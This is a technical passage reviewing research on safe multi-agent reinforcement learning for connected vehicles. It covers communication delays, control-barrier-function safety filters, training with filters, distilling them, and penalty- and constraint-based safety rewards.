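A direct braking message can still be much faster than the alternatives. *CADET* (Sharma, Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulated two cars in a line, with the front car making an emergency stop. In one version, the front car sent a braking message directly to the follower, with an assumed delay of 20 milliseconds and a maximum of 50. In the other, the follower sent camera images to a remote computer, which had to recognise the danger. Network delays were typically 30 milliseconds but reached 100 in the slowest 1% of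 cases, and image recognition took another 30 to 50.

With direct messages, the cars did not collide at any delay level tested, and the gap stayed above 12 metres even at 60 miles per hour. With remote image recognition, they collided when the network delay was at its 90th or 99th percentile. The comparison did not include a following car that recognises braking with its own computer. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 1.3 metres in 50 milliseconds, which is a small part of a 12-metre gap but far more than a clearance of 10 centimetres.

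An overloaded computer can make data late even if the radio link is fast. Sharma and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. With a roadside camera, the car braked in time even in poor visibility, when it often failed to do so with its own camera. But when five to ten other vehicles also used the roadside computer, its response time rose above 100 milliseconds.

The table combines these message rates and delays. The distances are for a full-size car at 13.9 m/s that starts to brake just after the last message its neighbour receives. Each distance is the error in the neighbour's estimate of where the car will stop if the neighbour assumes the car's speed is constant.

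| Message rate and delay | Age just before the next message | Age if one message is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per second, 20 ms (Smith and colleagues' model cars) | 0.22 s, 3.1 m | 0.42 s, 5.8 m |
| 10 per second, 50 ms (Sharma and colleagues' longest direct delay) | 0.15 s, 2.1 m | 0.25 s, 3.5 m |
| 10 per second, 200 ms (Smith and colleagues' upper estimate) | 0.30 s, 4.2 m | 0.40 s, 5.6 m |

How often the right-hand column applies is unclear, because neither Smith and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues report a measured rate of lost messages.

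### Keeping a larger margin

One way to handle late data is to keep more distance. Smith and colleagues put a CBF filter on each car, assume that neighbours' data may be out of date by up to a maximum delay, and enlarge the safety margin to match. They do not say how large the margin is. In the car-following example, the extra distance must equal the speed multiplied by the age of the data, which is 5 metres at 25 m/s with data 0.2 seconds old.

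With the half-second gaps of Hegde and Bouroche's shields, a 5-metre car at 25 m/s needs 17.5 metres of lane. Adding a 5-metre margin to each gap would reduce the number of cars that fit by 22%. A merging car would need an opening of about 40 metres instead of 30, because the margin applies both ahead of it and behind it.

The larger margins shrink the set of states the filter allows, although Smith and colleagues write that they enlarge it. A gap of 4 metres is allowed if the required distance is 3 metres but not if it is 5. Cars are also more likely to be outside the smaller set, for example when A merges in front of C.

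Like the one-step filters described earlier, this filter can run out of safe actions, and the emergency stop that follows may come too late. Its safety guarantee, which Smith and colleagues describe as formal, holds only while a safe action exists and no message is delayed beyond the assumed maximum.

Choosing that maximum delay is difficult. If a designer allows for 50 milliseconds, the guarantee fails whenever a message takes longer. Allowing for 300 milliseconds makes every car keep a larger distance all the time, even though most messages arrive much sooner.

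Delays inside the car cause the same problem. *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2025) calculates how closely cars in a platoon can follow each other if each responds late to its own commands and small disturbances must not grow as they pass from car to car. If the response may be up to half a second late, a follower that relies on its sensors needs a gap of at least 1 second. If it also receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio, a gap of about 0.67 seconds can be enough.

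At 25 m/s, the messages let each car follow about 8 metres closer. If the messages stop after a platoon has closed up this far, each follower has to widen its gap by those 8 metres to meet the limit for cars without messages, and has to do so with less information.

### Training with old data

The other fix is to train the policy with delayed messages. In Smith and colleagues' training, each car receives current data about its own surroundings but older data from its neighbours. It can learn, for instance, to leave more room before changing lanes because a neighbour may have moved since sending its last message.

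Some policies were trained with a fixed delay of one, two or five time steps, and others with a delay that varied between zero and five. Either a simple feedback controller or a predictive one that plans several steps ahead carried out the policy's manoeuvres. The safety constraints apply with both controllers.

The paper does not give the length of a simulated step in seconds. If it matches the model cars, which make ten decisions a second, a one-step delay would be a tenth of a second, at least five times the measured delay, and a five-step delay would be half a second, at least 25 times the measured delay. Much of the training would then be for networks far slower than the one on the cars.

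The table shows how the policies performed over 50 test episodes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The collision figures appear to be totals, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards, so higher is better.

| Version | Delay in steps | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, predictive controller | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| Full method, predictive controller | 2 | 2 | 125 |
| Full method, predictive controller | 5 | 1 | 162 |
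| Full method, predictive controller | varying, 0–5 | 0 | 140 |
| Full method, feedback controller | 2 | 2 | 130 |
| Full method, feedback controller | varying, 0–5 | 0 | 124 |
| Random noise in training | 2 | 10 | 95 |
| No delays in training, predictive controller | 2 | 15 | 76 |
| No safety filter | 2 | 42 | 29 |
| No safety filter or robust training | 2 | 45 | 25 |

At a delay of two steps, training with delays reduced collisions from 15 to 2. The safety filter made a bigger difference, since policies without it had 42 collisions even after training with delays. Adding random noise to the observations, a common way to prepare a policy for imperfect data, worked less well than training with delays.

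However, the filter did not prevent every collision. Despite its formal guarantee, the full method still had one or two collisions at some of the fixed delays, which Smith and colleagues do not explain. They conclude that training with varying delays makes policies more robust, but the difference between zero and two collisions in 50 episodes could easily be chance. The return was also highest at the longest fixed delay, which is odd because older data should not help a car drive better. Differences between training runs may explain this.

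#### On model cars

Smith and colleagues then ran the trained policies on tenth-scale cars without further training. Each car had a laser scanner, a depth camera, a motion sensor and a small onboard computer that ran the policy and the filter. The cars drove on a miniature three-lane motorway and a two-lane oval, with zero, one or two obstacles. The table shows collisions and completion times on the three-lane track.

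| Version | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying delay, predictive controller | 0, 33.1 s | 0, 34.0 s | 0, 34.5 s |
| Fixed two-step delay, predictive controller | 0, 33.6 s | 0, 34.8 s | 0, 35.2 s |
| Varying delay, feedback controller | 0, 34.2 s | 0, 35.4 s | 0, 36.1 s |
| Fixed two-step delay, feedback controller | 0, 34.8 s | 0, 36.0 s | 0, 36.8 s |
| No delays in training, predictive controller | 0, 34.5 s | 1, 35.3 s | 2, 36.1 s |
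| No messages, feedback controller | 0, 36.7 s | 1, 37.9 s | 1, 39.5 s |
| No safety filter, feedback controller | 1, 36.8 s | 2, 37.5 s | 3, 38.0 s |
| Random noise in training | 2, 36.5 s | 3, 37.8 s | 5, 39.2 s |

All cars with both the filter and training with delays avoided collisions and finished sooner than the cars without the filter. With the predictive controller, training with varying delays rather than a fixed delay saved 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. On the oval, the full method again had no collisions and took between 47.5 and 52.4 seconds.

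These results need some caution because Smith and colleagues do not report how many runs each figure comes from. The collision counts on the oval are also identical to those on the three-lane track for all eight versions and every number of obstacles, which would be surprising if the tests were independent.

A policy trained for one delay may not stay safe at another. Smith and colleagues report testing both matched and mismatched delays, and say that policies trained with varying delays remained stable when the real delay differed, but neither of their results tables separates the two cases. Their experiment with model cars comes closest to a mismatched test, since policies trained with a two-step delay ran on a network with a delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds. Even that test may not have been mismatched, because they also mention using a varying-delay model on the cars, which makes the total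 delay unclear.

The tests suggest that late messages are better than none. Among cars with the safety filter, the feedback controller and training with delays, those that exchanged messages finished the three-lane track 1.9 to 3.4 seconds sooner than those that did not. They also had no collisions, while the cars without messages had one in the tests with one obstacle and one in the tests with two. In dense interactions, messages reduced the share of actions that the filter corrected from 18.7% to 11.4%, because a policy that receives its neighbours' positions and speeds proposes fewer unsafe actions.

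### When the data are wrong

A late message was correct when the car sent it, but data can also be wrong from the start because a sensor is faulty or someone has tampered with the message.

Researchers have tried to prepare policies for this by training them with errors in their observations. An early example for CAVs was SR-MAPPO, a 2023 version of MAPPO designed for perturbed state data. Smith and colleagues take a similar approach, training a second network alongside the usual critic to estimate how well a car will do if observation errors lead it to choose a worse action. The policy then learns to do well on this worst-case estimate as well as the critic's. For example, if A's data place C 30 metres behind but could be wrong by 10 metres, waiting may score better than a merge that is safe only at 30 metres.

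There is little evidence that robust training helps. In the CARLA tests without a safety filter, it reduced collisions only from 45 to 42, and Smith and colleagues do not show the same comparison with the filter on.

Training for safety does not by itself protect agents against manipulated data. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested several leading methods that train agents to keep an expected safety cost below a limit. When some agents received manipulated observations, safety costs rose substantially, but the agents did their task about as well as before. If CAVs behaved the same way, they would have more collisions or near misses but still arrive on time, so an operator who monitored only travel times could miss the problem.

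A run-time filter can't correct false data either, because it uses that data in its own calculations. If C reports that it is 40 metres behind A when it is actually 10, A's filter may approve a merge directly in front of C. Xu and colleagues' proof is also vulnerable to false routes, because it assumes that each car brakes along the route it has announced.

Cars can check some messages with their own sensors. Deshpande and Jankovic's controller can use these sensors to compare what other cars do with what it calculated they would do. The comparison takes time, and Deshpande and Jankovic note that a slower correction may require a larger safety margin. Sensors cannot check a message about a vehicle hidden behind a truck or round a bend, where radio messages are most useful.

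## Training with a safety filter in the loop

A filter can also run while the cars are learning. This would meet the standard in Lenka and Bouroche's 2022 review, which allows no unsafe states even during training, and would let a policy practise on a new road layout without crashing. But a policy learns from the results of its actions, and a filter changes those actions before they take effect.

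### Which action to store

During training, a policy tries out actions at random. Suppose car A is approaching a stopped car, and its policy draws an acceleration from a bell curve with an average μ of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m/s². The policy draws 2.3 m/s², the filter lowers this to 0.5 m/s², the highest value it allows, and the simulator moves the car and returns a reward. The designer must decide whether the learning algorithm should credit that reward to the 2.3 the policy drew or the 0.5 the car carried out.

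*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four options for what to store for training when a safety filter corrects a single agent's action: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for the correction, the executed action, or both the penalized proposed action and the executed action. The right choice depends on the algorithm. An on-policy algorithm such as MAPPO learns only from actions its current policy has just drawn, while an off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions from other sources.

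Xu and colleagues use MAPPO and store the proposed action with the logarithm of its probability. The update formula shows why. Leaving out MAPPO's clipping, the policy changes in proportion to the average of

advantage · ∇ log π(a | o)

where the advantage is how much better the result was than the critic's estimate. For a bell curve, the second factor, taken with respect to μ, is (a − μ)/σ². The policy's own draws fall evenly on both sides of μ, so this factor averages zero, and μ moves only if some draws do better than others.

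If the software stored the executed 0.5 instead, the factor would be (0.5 − 2)/0.25 = −6 at almost every step. A better-than-expected result would pull μ sharply down towards 0.5, and a worse-than-expected result would push it up, further into the unsafe range. Neither update would depend much on which proposal was better.

When training stores the proposed action, the safety filter is effectively part of the environment. It converts each proposed action into a movement by a fixed rule, so MAPPO is doing ordinary on-policy learning in a slightly different environment.

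A designer could also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that both versions produce identical updates for one group of on-policy algorithms. The proof does not cover the clipped updates that MAPPO uses.

### Many proposals, one result

Proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² all become 0.5, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. In the formula above, these draws all have the same advantage, so they cancel out and μ doesn't change. Only draws below 0.5 provide any information. About one draw in six falls below 0.5 when μ is 1, but only about one in 740 does when μ is 2, so the further μ moves into the unsafe range, the less the policy learns about how to return to the safe range.

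This can reduce performance even with the filter on. If gentle braking would be better for A than accelerating at 0.5 m/s², a policy that keeps proposing 2 m/s² will rarely discover this. Markgraf and colleagues show the effect with a simulated quadrotor whose policy does not explore at random. After 50 updates, the policy still proposed an unsafe action, and the filter did not correct it to the best safe one. Making the filter part of such a policy creates a different obstacle to learning, because the derivative of the filter's output is zero in the blocked direction. More directions are blocked when several limits apply at once, so a car squeezed between two others and a lane edge may get almost no learning signal for its speed or steering.

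The training trouble with Hegde and Bouroche's Hybrid Safety Shield in dense traffic looks like the same effect with discrete actions.

A projecting filter also skews the car's training experience. Krasowski and colleagues point out that it replaces every unsafe action the agent proposes with one at the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries these actions far more often than ones well inside the range. The filter also never lets the car get dangerously close to another, so the policy has no experience of handling that situation.

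The policy's unsafe proposals don't cause collisions while the filter runs, so training doesn't push the policy to stop making them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots with a filter and soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

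### Two merging cars

With several cars, a filter's decision also affects cars it does not control. The following example is an inference from how the learning works, since Xu and colleagues did not measure how filters shift credit between cars.

Suppose vehicle A is on the ramp and vehicle C is slightly behind it on the motorway. A's policy proposes to move in, and C's proposes to hold its speed. C's filter brakes C, and A merges. The software stores "move in" for A with a good result, so A's policy becomes more likely to move in next time, even though A succeeded only because C's filter made room.

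C loses speed, and the software records this loss with the action "hold speed". C cannot learn much from it, because accelerating or braking too gently would have led to the same correction. The critic learns to predict the loss, so the advantage shrinks to zero. C can still learn to leave a gap several steps earlier, but the link between that choice and the later loss is harder to detect.

The cars in Xu and colleagues' study all share one policy network, so the same policy learns to push in from the ramp and not to yield on the motorway. A merging car and a motorway car that both follow this policy crash unless the filters are running.

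Averaging rewards over neighbours, as Chen and colleagues do at the on-ramp, would pass part of C's loss on to A and discourage A from pushing in. But C could not learn from the averaged reward which of its own proposals was better.

### Charging for corrections

A common remedy is an intervention penalty, which lowers a car's reward whenever its filter changes an action. Xu and colleagues subtract

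3 · Δt · (|a − a_nom| / v_max + |ω − ω_nom| / δ_max)

at every time step of Δt = 0.1 seconds. Here a and ω are the acceleration and steering rate after filtering, a_nom and ω_nom are the proposed ones, v_max is the top speed of 13.9 m/s, and δ_max is the largest steering angle.

If the filter lowers A's acceleration from 3 to 0.5 m/s², A loses 0.054 points. It would lose 0.032 points for proposing 2 m/s² and 0.011 for proposing 1 m/s². All three proposals still lead to the same movement, but their rewards now differ, so the policy can learn to propose accelerations in the safe range again. Krasowski and colleagues found that such penalties improved training in single-agent tasks with a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor.

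The penalty can also make the policy more cautious than the filter requires. A car could in principle avoid the penalty without driving any differently, by proposing exactly what the filter would allow. But a policy that samples its actions from a normal distribution centered on the filter's limit would exceed the limit half the time, so it has to center them some way below it. A policy that observes only part of the traffic also has to estimate where the limit is. If the penalty's weight is too high, a car may pass up a safe merge because the expected penalty for corrections outweighs the reward for merging.

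With several cars, it also matters which one is penalized. In the merging example, C is penalized because its filter intervened, although A caused the conflict, so C learns to yield and A does not learn to wait. Xu and colleagues' formula for dividing the spare distance between two cars probably also affects which car is penalized, since the car with the smaller share reaches its limit sooner, and may therefore influence which car learns to give way.

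### Fine-tuning without collisions

Xu and colleagues tested training with a safety filter by further training the ten unsafe policies from their filter comparison. For each filter, they trained every policy in two separate runs, one on the map it was first trained on (the roundabout or the intersection) and one on the other map, for a total of 20 runs per filter. Each run covered about 5.7 hours of simulated traffic with 12 or 16 cars.

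Every 20 updates, the policies also drove for eight simulated minutes without a filter, to test whether they had become safer themselves. Before fine-tuning, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre in this test.

| Filter during fine-tuning | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| One step, exact distances between convex shapes | 0.05 | 0.18 |
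| Backup CBF with fixed horizon | 0 | 0.07 |
| Predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-horizon CBF | 0 | 0.04 |

All three filters that check a braking manoeuvre prevented every collision during fine-tuning. Unfiltered cars would have had about 4,500 collisions per run if they averaged 25 km/h, half the speed limit, which is too many to train a policy on a real road. The backup CBF with a fixed horizon again left the certified set, in 19 of its 20 runs, so it was not guaranteed to prevent collisions even though it did.

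The policies trained with the backup-horizon filter became 95% safer, mostly within the first 40 updates. The number of cars reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies did not become safer by stopping the cars. With the filter switched back on, it changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%, and cars fell back to full braking 0.23 times per 1,000 car-steps, down from 3.1.

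Predictive shielding did just as well in the last column, even though it switches abruptly to full braking. The policy therefore seems able to learn from corrections even when they are large.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because every run with a filter also had the penalty. More training helped somewhat by itself, since the policies without a filter also improved, from 0.89 to 0.59. A CBF-based reward without a filter made the policies about as safe, but the cars had to collide during training to learn from it.

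A rate of 0.04 collisions per kilometre is one every 25 kilometres, including contact with lane edges. That is too high for a car to drive on the road without its filter. The filter still corrected each car about once every 1.6 seconds on average. Xu and colleagues also used only two maps, so it is unclear how safe the fine-tuned policies would be on other maps.

### Training the filter away

Gadipudi and colleagues use their safety filter only during training. The filter is a central quadratic program that needs the state and proposed action of every agent. It takes 0.3 milliseconds for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time available per step. After training, each agent acts on what it senses nearby, without the filter or any messages, and needs 0.6 milliseconds regardless of team size.

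The agents are discs with a 15-centimetre radius, moving in a 10-metre-square arena that has two or four round obstacles. In the main test, they start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. Some can set their velocity directly, while others control only their acceleration, as a car does.

To avoid aliasing, the training software stores the executed action and uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), an off-policy method whose critic evaluates only recorded actions. The policy imitates these actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. Because all of them have passed the filter, training never reinforces an unsafe proposal.

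But the records contain hardly any near-collisions, because the filter prevented them. The software therefore generates 256 traffic situations at each update. In 40% of them, agents are within 60 centimetres of an obstacle, a wall or another agent and heading towards it. The software then calculates what the filter would do if a simple goal-seeking controller were driving, and trains the policy to do the same. Agents can't crash during this step, called distillation, because they don't drive in the generated situations.

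The table shows results without a filter for agents that control their acceleration and sense only their surroundings. The policies were trained in a scene with three agents and four obstacles, then tested with 16 agents and two obstacles without further training. CBF-RL is an earlier method that trains with the filter, an intervention penalty and a CBF-based reward.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 agents | Agents that reached their goal, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 16 agents |
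|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 44.0% | 11.4% | – |
| IQL only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

Most of the safety comes from distillation. Reinforcement learning adds almost nothing in the training scene, but with 16 agents it raises the share that reach their goals from 92.6% to 99.6% and also increases collisions. The weight on distillation controls this trade-off. Raising it from 10 to 100 cut collisions among 16 agents from 36% to 1.3%, but the share reaching their goals in the training scene fell from 97.9% to 93.3%.

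CBF-RL's poor result may not contradict Xu and colleagues' success with an intervention penalty, because the two tests used different algorithms, vehicles and forms of penalty. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute CBF-RL's low arrival rate to its other reward term, which penalises approaching anything.

The agents with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across all their training scenes. A third of those episodes had only one agent, so the evidence on interaction comes from the other 1,200, which had three agents each.

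#### What the bound guarantees

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the safety margin h can fall when a policy copies the filter imperfectly. For agents that set their velocity directly, the filter lets h shrink no faster than αh, with α = 3 per second. If the policy never exceeds this rate by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α.

With ν = 0.15 m/s, for example, an agent can intrude at most 5 centimetres into its margin. The deeper it intrudes, the faster the rule requires it to move back out, so its errors do not accumulate. At 5 centimetres, the required retreat speed is 0.15 m/s, which cancels the error. The margin around obstacles is 7.5 centimetres, so the agent does not touch them.

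This holds only if the error stays small everywhere, and training can only make it small on average. A second result therefore turns the average error into a probability of collision. It assumes coverage, meaning that the agents do not encounter any kind of situation much more often than the training software generated it. The constant C measures how much more often. For an obstacle with margin ρ, the probability of a collision at any one time step is at most

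C · (average of ν²) / (αρ)²

For one policy with five agents, the published figures give an upper limit of about 4% on the probability of a collision at each step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and over that many steps the limit adds up to far more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing about a whole episode. In practice, the policy collided in 0.7% of episodes.

To check the theory, Gadipudi and colleagues audited 75 trained policies, including some trained with SAC and CBF-RL for comparison. The inequalities held in tens of millions of checks, as expected if the proof is correct. A more useful finding was that, among the 21 policies that control velocity, the training error had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the collision rate (1 would be a perfect match). A developer could therefore use the training error to discard the worst policies before letting them drive without a filter.

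The guarantee is weaker for agents that control their acceleration. The controller acts only 20 times a second, and in a deliberately difficult approach, the delay between actions alone used up 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on tests for these agents. Cars are in this group, and they are also harder to control than discs because they have to steer.

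#### Copying a filter that knows more

A central filter is also hard for an agent to copy because its output depends on what the other agents propose. Suppose a neighbour is equally likely to approach at 2 m/s or remain stationary, and the filter has to intervene in both cases. The agent's correct speeds in the two cases differ by 1 m/s. If the agent cannot tell the cases apart, it does best by choosing the midpoint, which is always wrong by 0.5 m/s.

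Gadipudi and colleagues prove that two agents cannot collide if each takes responsibility for half of the safety condition, regardless of what the other does, and comes close enough to satisfying that half. This split resembles the fixed shares in Xu and colleagues' filter, but here nothing enforces the halves at run time.

They also flew small quadrotors, three or five at a time, without a safety filter. In 17 of 18 flights, no drone touched anything. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles, and the policy steered them into each other. A motion-capture system supplied the positions and a laptop ran the policy for all the drones, so the flights did not test onboard sensing.

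### Keeping the filter or removing it

Gadipudi and colleagues' main reason for removing the filter is the amount of computation a central program requires. This reason applies less to Xu and colleagues' divided filter, which stays fast even with 50 cars. Removing that filter would still mean the cars no longer had to exchange messages.

Keeping the filter protects a car only while the filter's assumptions hold. If messages stop or the brakes are weaker than expected, the car's safety depends partly on how well the policy drives by itself. The intervention penalty is therefore useful even if the designer never plans to switch the filter off, because a policy with 0.04 collisions per kilometre is a much better backup than one with 0.89. Neither work tests a filter that fails during a drive.

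Without a filter, nothing stops a car from taking an unsafe action in a situation its training did not cover. The policy trained with three agents had no collisions in randomly arranged scenes with up to eight agents, but with twenty agents it collided in 3.3% of episodes. The number of nearby cars on a motorway can change within seconds.

Gadipudi and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which each agent continuously calculates how far its action violates its half of the condition. They would use this number to decide where the policy needs more training. On a car, the same number could trigger braking, but that would also require checking that the car still had room to stop, as the backup-horizon filter does.

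Neither approach has included human drivers in training. The cars or robots in these experiments all learned among copies of themselves, with filters that made every neighbour behave safely. A car that has learned to push in because filtered cars always brake may try the same in front of a human driver, who might not brake.

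## Teaching safety through penalties and cost limits

A policy can also learn to drive safely without a filter if the designer subtracts points for dangerous actions or limits the average harm the policy may cause. Neither method adds computing time or radio messages once the cars are on the road, and training can include simulated human drivers, whom most filters leave out. However, neither method checks an action before the car carries it out.

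### Penalties that start before the crash

Agents learn slowly from a collision penalty, because the action that made the crash unavoidable may have come twenty time steps earlier. Designers therefore also penalise situations that look dangerous. A common measure of danger is the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If car A approaches a stopped car at 13.9 m/s and is 27.8 metres away, the TTC is 2 seconds.

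TTC assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and ignores how well they can brake. With a threshold of 1 second and A travelling at 13.9 m/s, the penalty starts 13.9 metres from the stopped car, although A needs 16 metres to stop. At 4 m/s it starts 4 metres away, three times the distance A needs to stop. The designer has to find a compromise threshold by trial.

A reward can instead use the CBF condition. The training software takes the actions that all the cars propose, calculates whether they would satisfy the condition, and turns any shortfall into a penalty. It has no quadratic program to solve, because it only measures the violation and does not correct it. In the notation of the one-step filter, the penalty is

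−min(shortfall / threshold, 1), where shortfall = max(0, (1 − λ) · h(now) − h(next))

In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) compared such a reward with one based on TTC and one based on distance. They simulated model-sized cars at a four-way intersection and trained policies with many thresholds. In a one-minute test, policies earned a point for each car that left the intersection and lost a point for each collision, with a small additional penalty for rough driving.

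| Safety reward | Thresholds to tune | Average score | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF condition | 1 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| TTC | 2 | −2.3 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Distance | 2 | −2.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The CBF reward worked with every threshold tested, while the TTC and distance rewards often failed. But a well-tuned TTC reward came close to it, so the main benefit was easier tuning. The study does not show how much safer the policies were, because the score mixes arrivals with collisions. Nine arrivals and one collision count the same as eight arrivals and no collisions. Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how strongly a CBF filter would have corrected each reward's best policy. The correction was 1.3% for the CBF reward, 1.9% for TTC and 10% for distance.

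This reward also penalizes a violation less as traffic grows, because it averages the penalty over all other cars. If A is about to hit one of ten cars, the penalty is only a tenth of what it would be if that were the only other car. In their later work, Xu and colleagues count only the worst violation, so cars at a safe distance no longer reduce the penalty.

#### Looking ahead helps, but only on familiar roads

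The later work also measured collisions. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three rewards, five on the roundabout map and five on the intersection map. All three rewards gave the same points for progress and the same penalties for collisions. One also penalised a low TTC, another a violation of the one-step condition, and the third a violation of the condition that checks a whole stop. They then tested each policy on both maps without a filter.

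| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map | Arrivals per second, training map | Arrivals per second, other map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| One-step CBF | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Whole-stop CBF | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

On the training map, the one-step reward barely outperformed the TTC reward, and the difference could be chance. The two rewards follow nearly the same rule for a stationary obstacle, because the one-step condition allows A to hold its speed v as long as the TTC, h / v, is at least Δt / λ. In this test, λ = 0.2 and Δt = 0.1 seconds, so the limit is a TTC of half a second. At 13.9 m/s, that is about 7 metres, the same distance at which the one-step filter acts, which is too late. The whole-stop reward starts to penalise A about 23 metres away, when braking still helps.

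By the end of training, the policies with the whole-stop reward drove at 38 to 40% of the speed limit, compared with 47 to 51% for the others. About as many cars still reached their exits, probably because a car that collides has to start again on a new route.

On the other map, collisions rose twelvefold to 0.59 per kilometre. This is a hard test because each policy had trained on a single map, and more varied training might narrow the gap. But a reward affects driving only through what the policy learns from it, so the policy has to generalise to an unfamiliar road, whereas a filter runs the same calculation there.

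### A limit on the average

Adding penalties to the reward leaves the designer to guess how much a collision should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. The cars receive a reward r and a safety cost c at every step, and the policy has to solve

maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
subject to the expected sum c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d

where d is the limit. The designer now chooses an acceptable amount of harm, and the algorithm works out how much caution that requires.

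Suppose a collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit d is 0.01 per episode. Ignoring the discount factor γ, a policy that crashes in one of every hundred episodes satisfies the limit. If an episode is one trip, a commuter who makes two trips a day would have about seven collisions a year.

The limit also doesn't restrict which episodes end in a collision. A policy could crash every time the human driver H closes the gap and still meet the limit, as long as H does so in only 1% of episodes and the policy never crashes otherwise. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision after 20 seconds counts as only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 of a collision, so the same limit would allow such late collisions in about 7% of episodes.

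A much lower limit is hard to enforce because the algorithm has to estimate the cost from recorded driving. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes has a 60% chance of completing 50 episodes without a crash, in which case its estimated cost is zero. Designers therefore often include near misses, such as moments of low TTC, in the cost. Near misses happen often enough to measure, but the limit then no longer corresponds to a collision rate.

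#### A price that adjusts itself

The most common way to enforce the limit uses a Lagrange multiplier, which works like a price p on safety costs. The policy learns to maximise

expected reward − p · (expected cost − d)

and after each round of training, the software updates the price:

p ← max(0, p + η · (measured cost − d))

The constant η sets how fast the penalty for a collision changes. With η = 1,000, a limit of 0.01 and a measured cost of 0.03, the penalty rises by 20 points. If the measured cost falls below the limit, the penalty falls.

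The penalty weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the policy is already improving, so it overshoots. The cars then drive too cautiously, the weight falls, and collisions return. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes such methods as prone to oscillation, prone to violating the limit, and heavily dependent on their settings. Its own single-agent method gives the policy a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off as the cost falls further, so extreme caution earns little more, and it turns smoothly into a penalty above the limit.

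#### Small steps

Before updating a policy, trust-region methods use recorded drives to predict the reward and cost of slightly different policies. They then choose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost meets the limit. The predictions are reliable only near the policy that produced the recordings, so these methods also limit how much the new policy can differ from it. They usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to each action.

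For example, if the KL limit is 0.1, one update can shift a car that merges or waits with equal probability to merging at most 71% of the time. Several updates can still change its behaviour completely, but the software measures the cost again after each one. The best-known method of this type, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), requires a lot of computation, and Hazra and colleagues note that its approximations also reduce performance.

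### Several cars under a limit

With many cars, the designer has to choose between limiting the team's total cost and limiting each car's cost. A team of ten can stay within a total limit even if one car drives dangerously, as long as the other nine are careful. Individual limits prevent this, but some cars have harder tasks than others, so a limit that the cars on the motorway meet easily may be impossible for the car on the ramp.

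Individual limits can also fail when cars update at the same time. Suppose two cars at a narrow crossing each go without looking in 10% of cases, so they crash in 1% of cases, and each has a crash limit of 2%. Each car's software correctly calculates that, if the other car does not change, going without looking in 20% of cases would raise its crash rate to exactly 2%. If both cars make this update, they crash in 0.2 · 0.2 = 4% of cases, twice the limit.

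MACPO, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the trust-region method to teams and avoids this mistake by updating the agents one after another. After car 1 has moved to 20%, car 2 accounts for the change and stays at 10%. The same group's MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the computationally demanding constrained step with multipliers. The group's experiments used simulated robots, not traffic. A later variant, Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian (2024), needs information only from nearby agents in a network, so each agent's calculation no longer grows with the whole team.

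Multipliers have another problem when all the vehicles are learning. While C yields to A on the ramp, A has few collisions, so its multiplier lowers the collision penalty and A merges more aggressively. If C then learns to yield less often, A's penalty rises only after collisions have increased, and by then C may have changed its behavior again.

### Which car to blame

A cost signal can also reach the wrong car. Suppose A, B and C drive in one lane, with A in front and C at the back. A brakes hard for no good reason, B stops just in time, and C runs into B. With individual costs, B and C receive a cost for the collision and A does not. C may learn to keep a longer gap, which is useful. B may learn to brake more gently, which makes it more likely to hit A next time. A learns nothing from the collision, so it will keep braking hard for no good reason.

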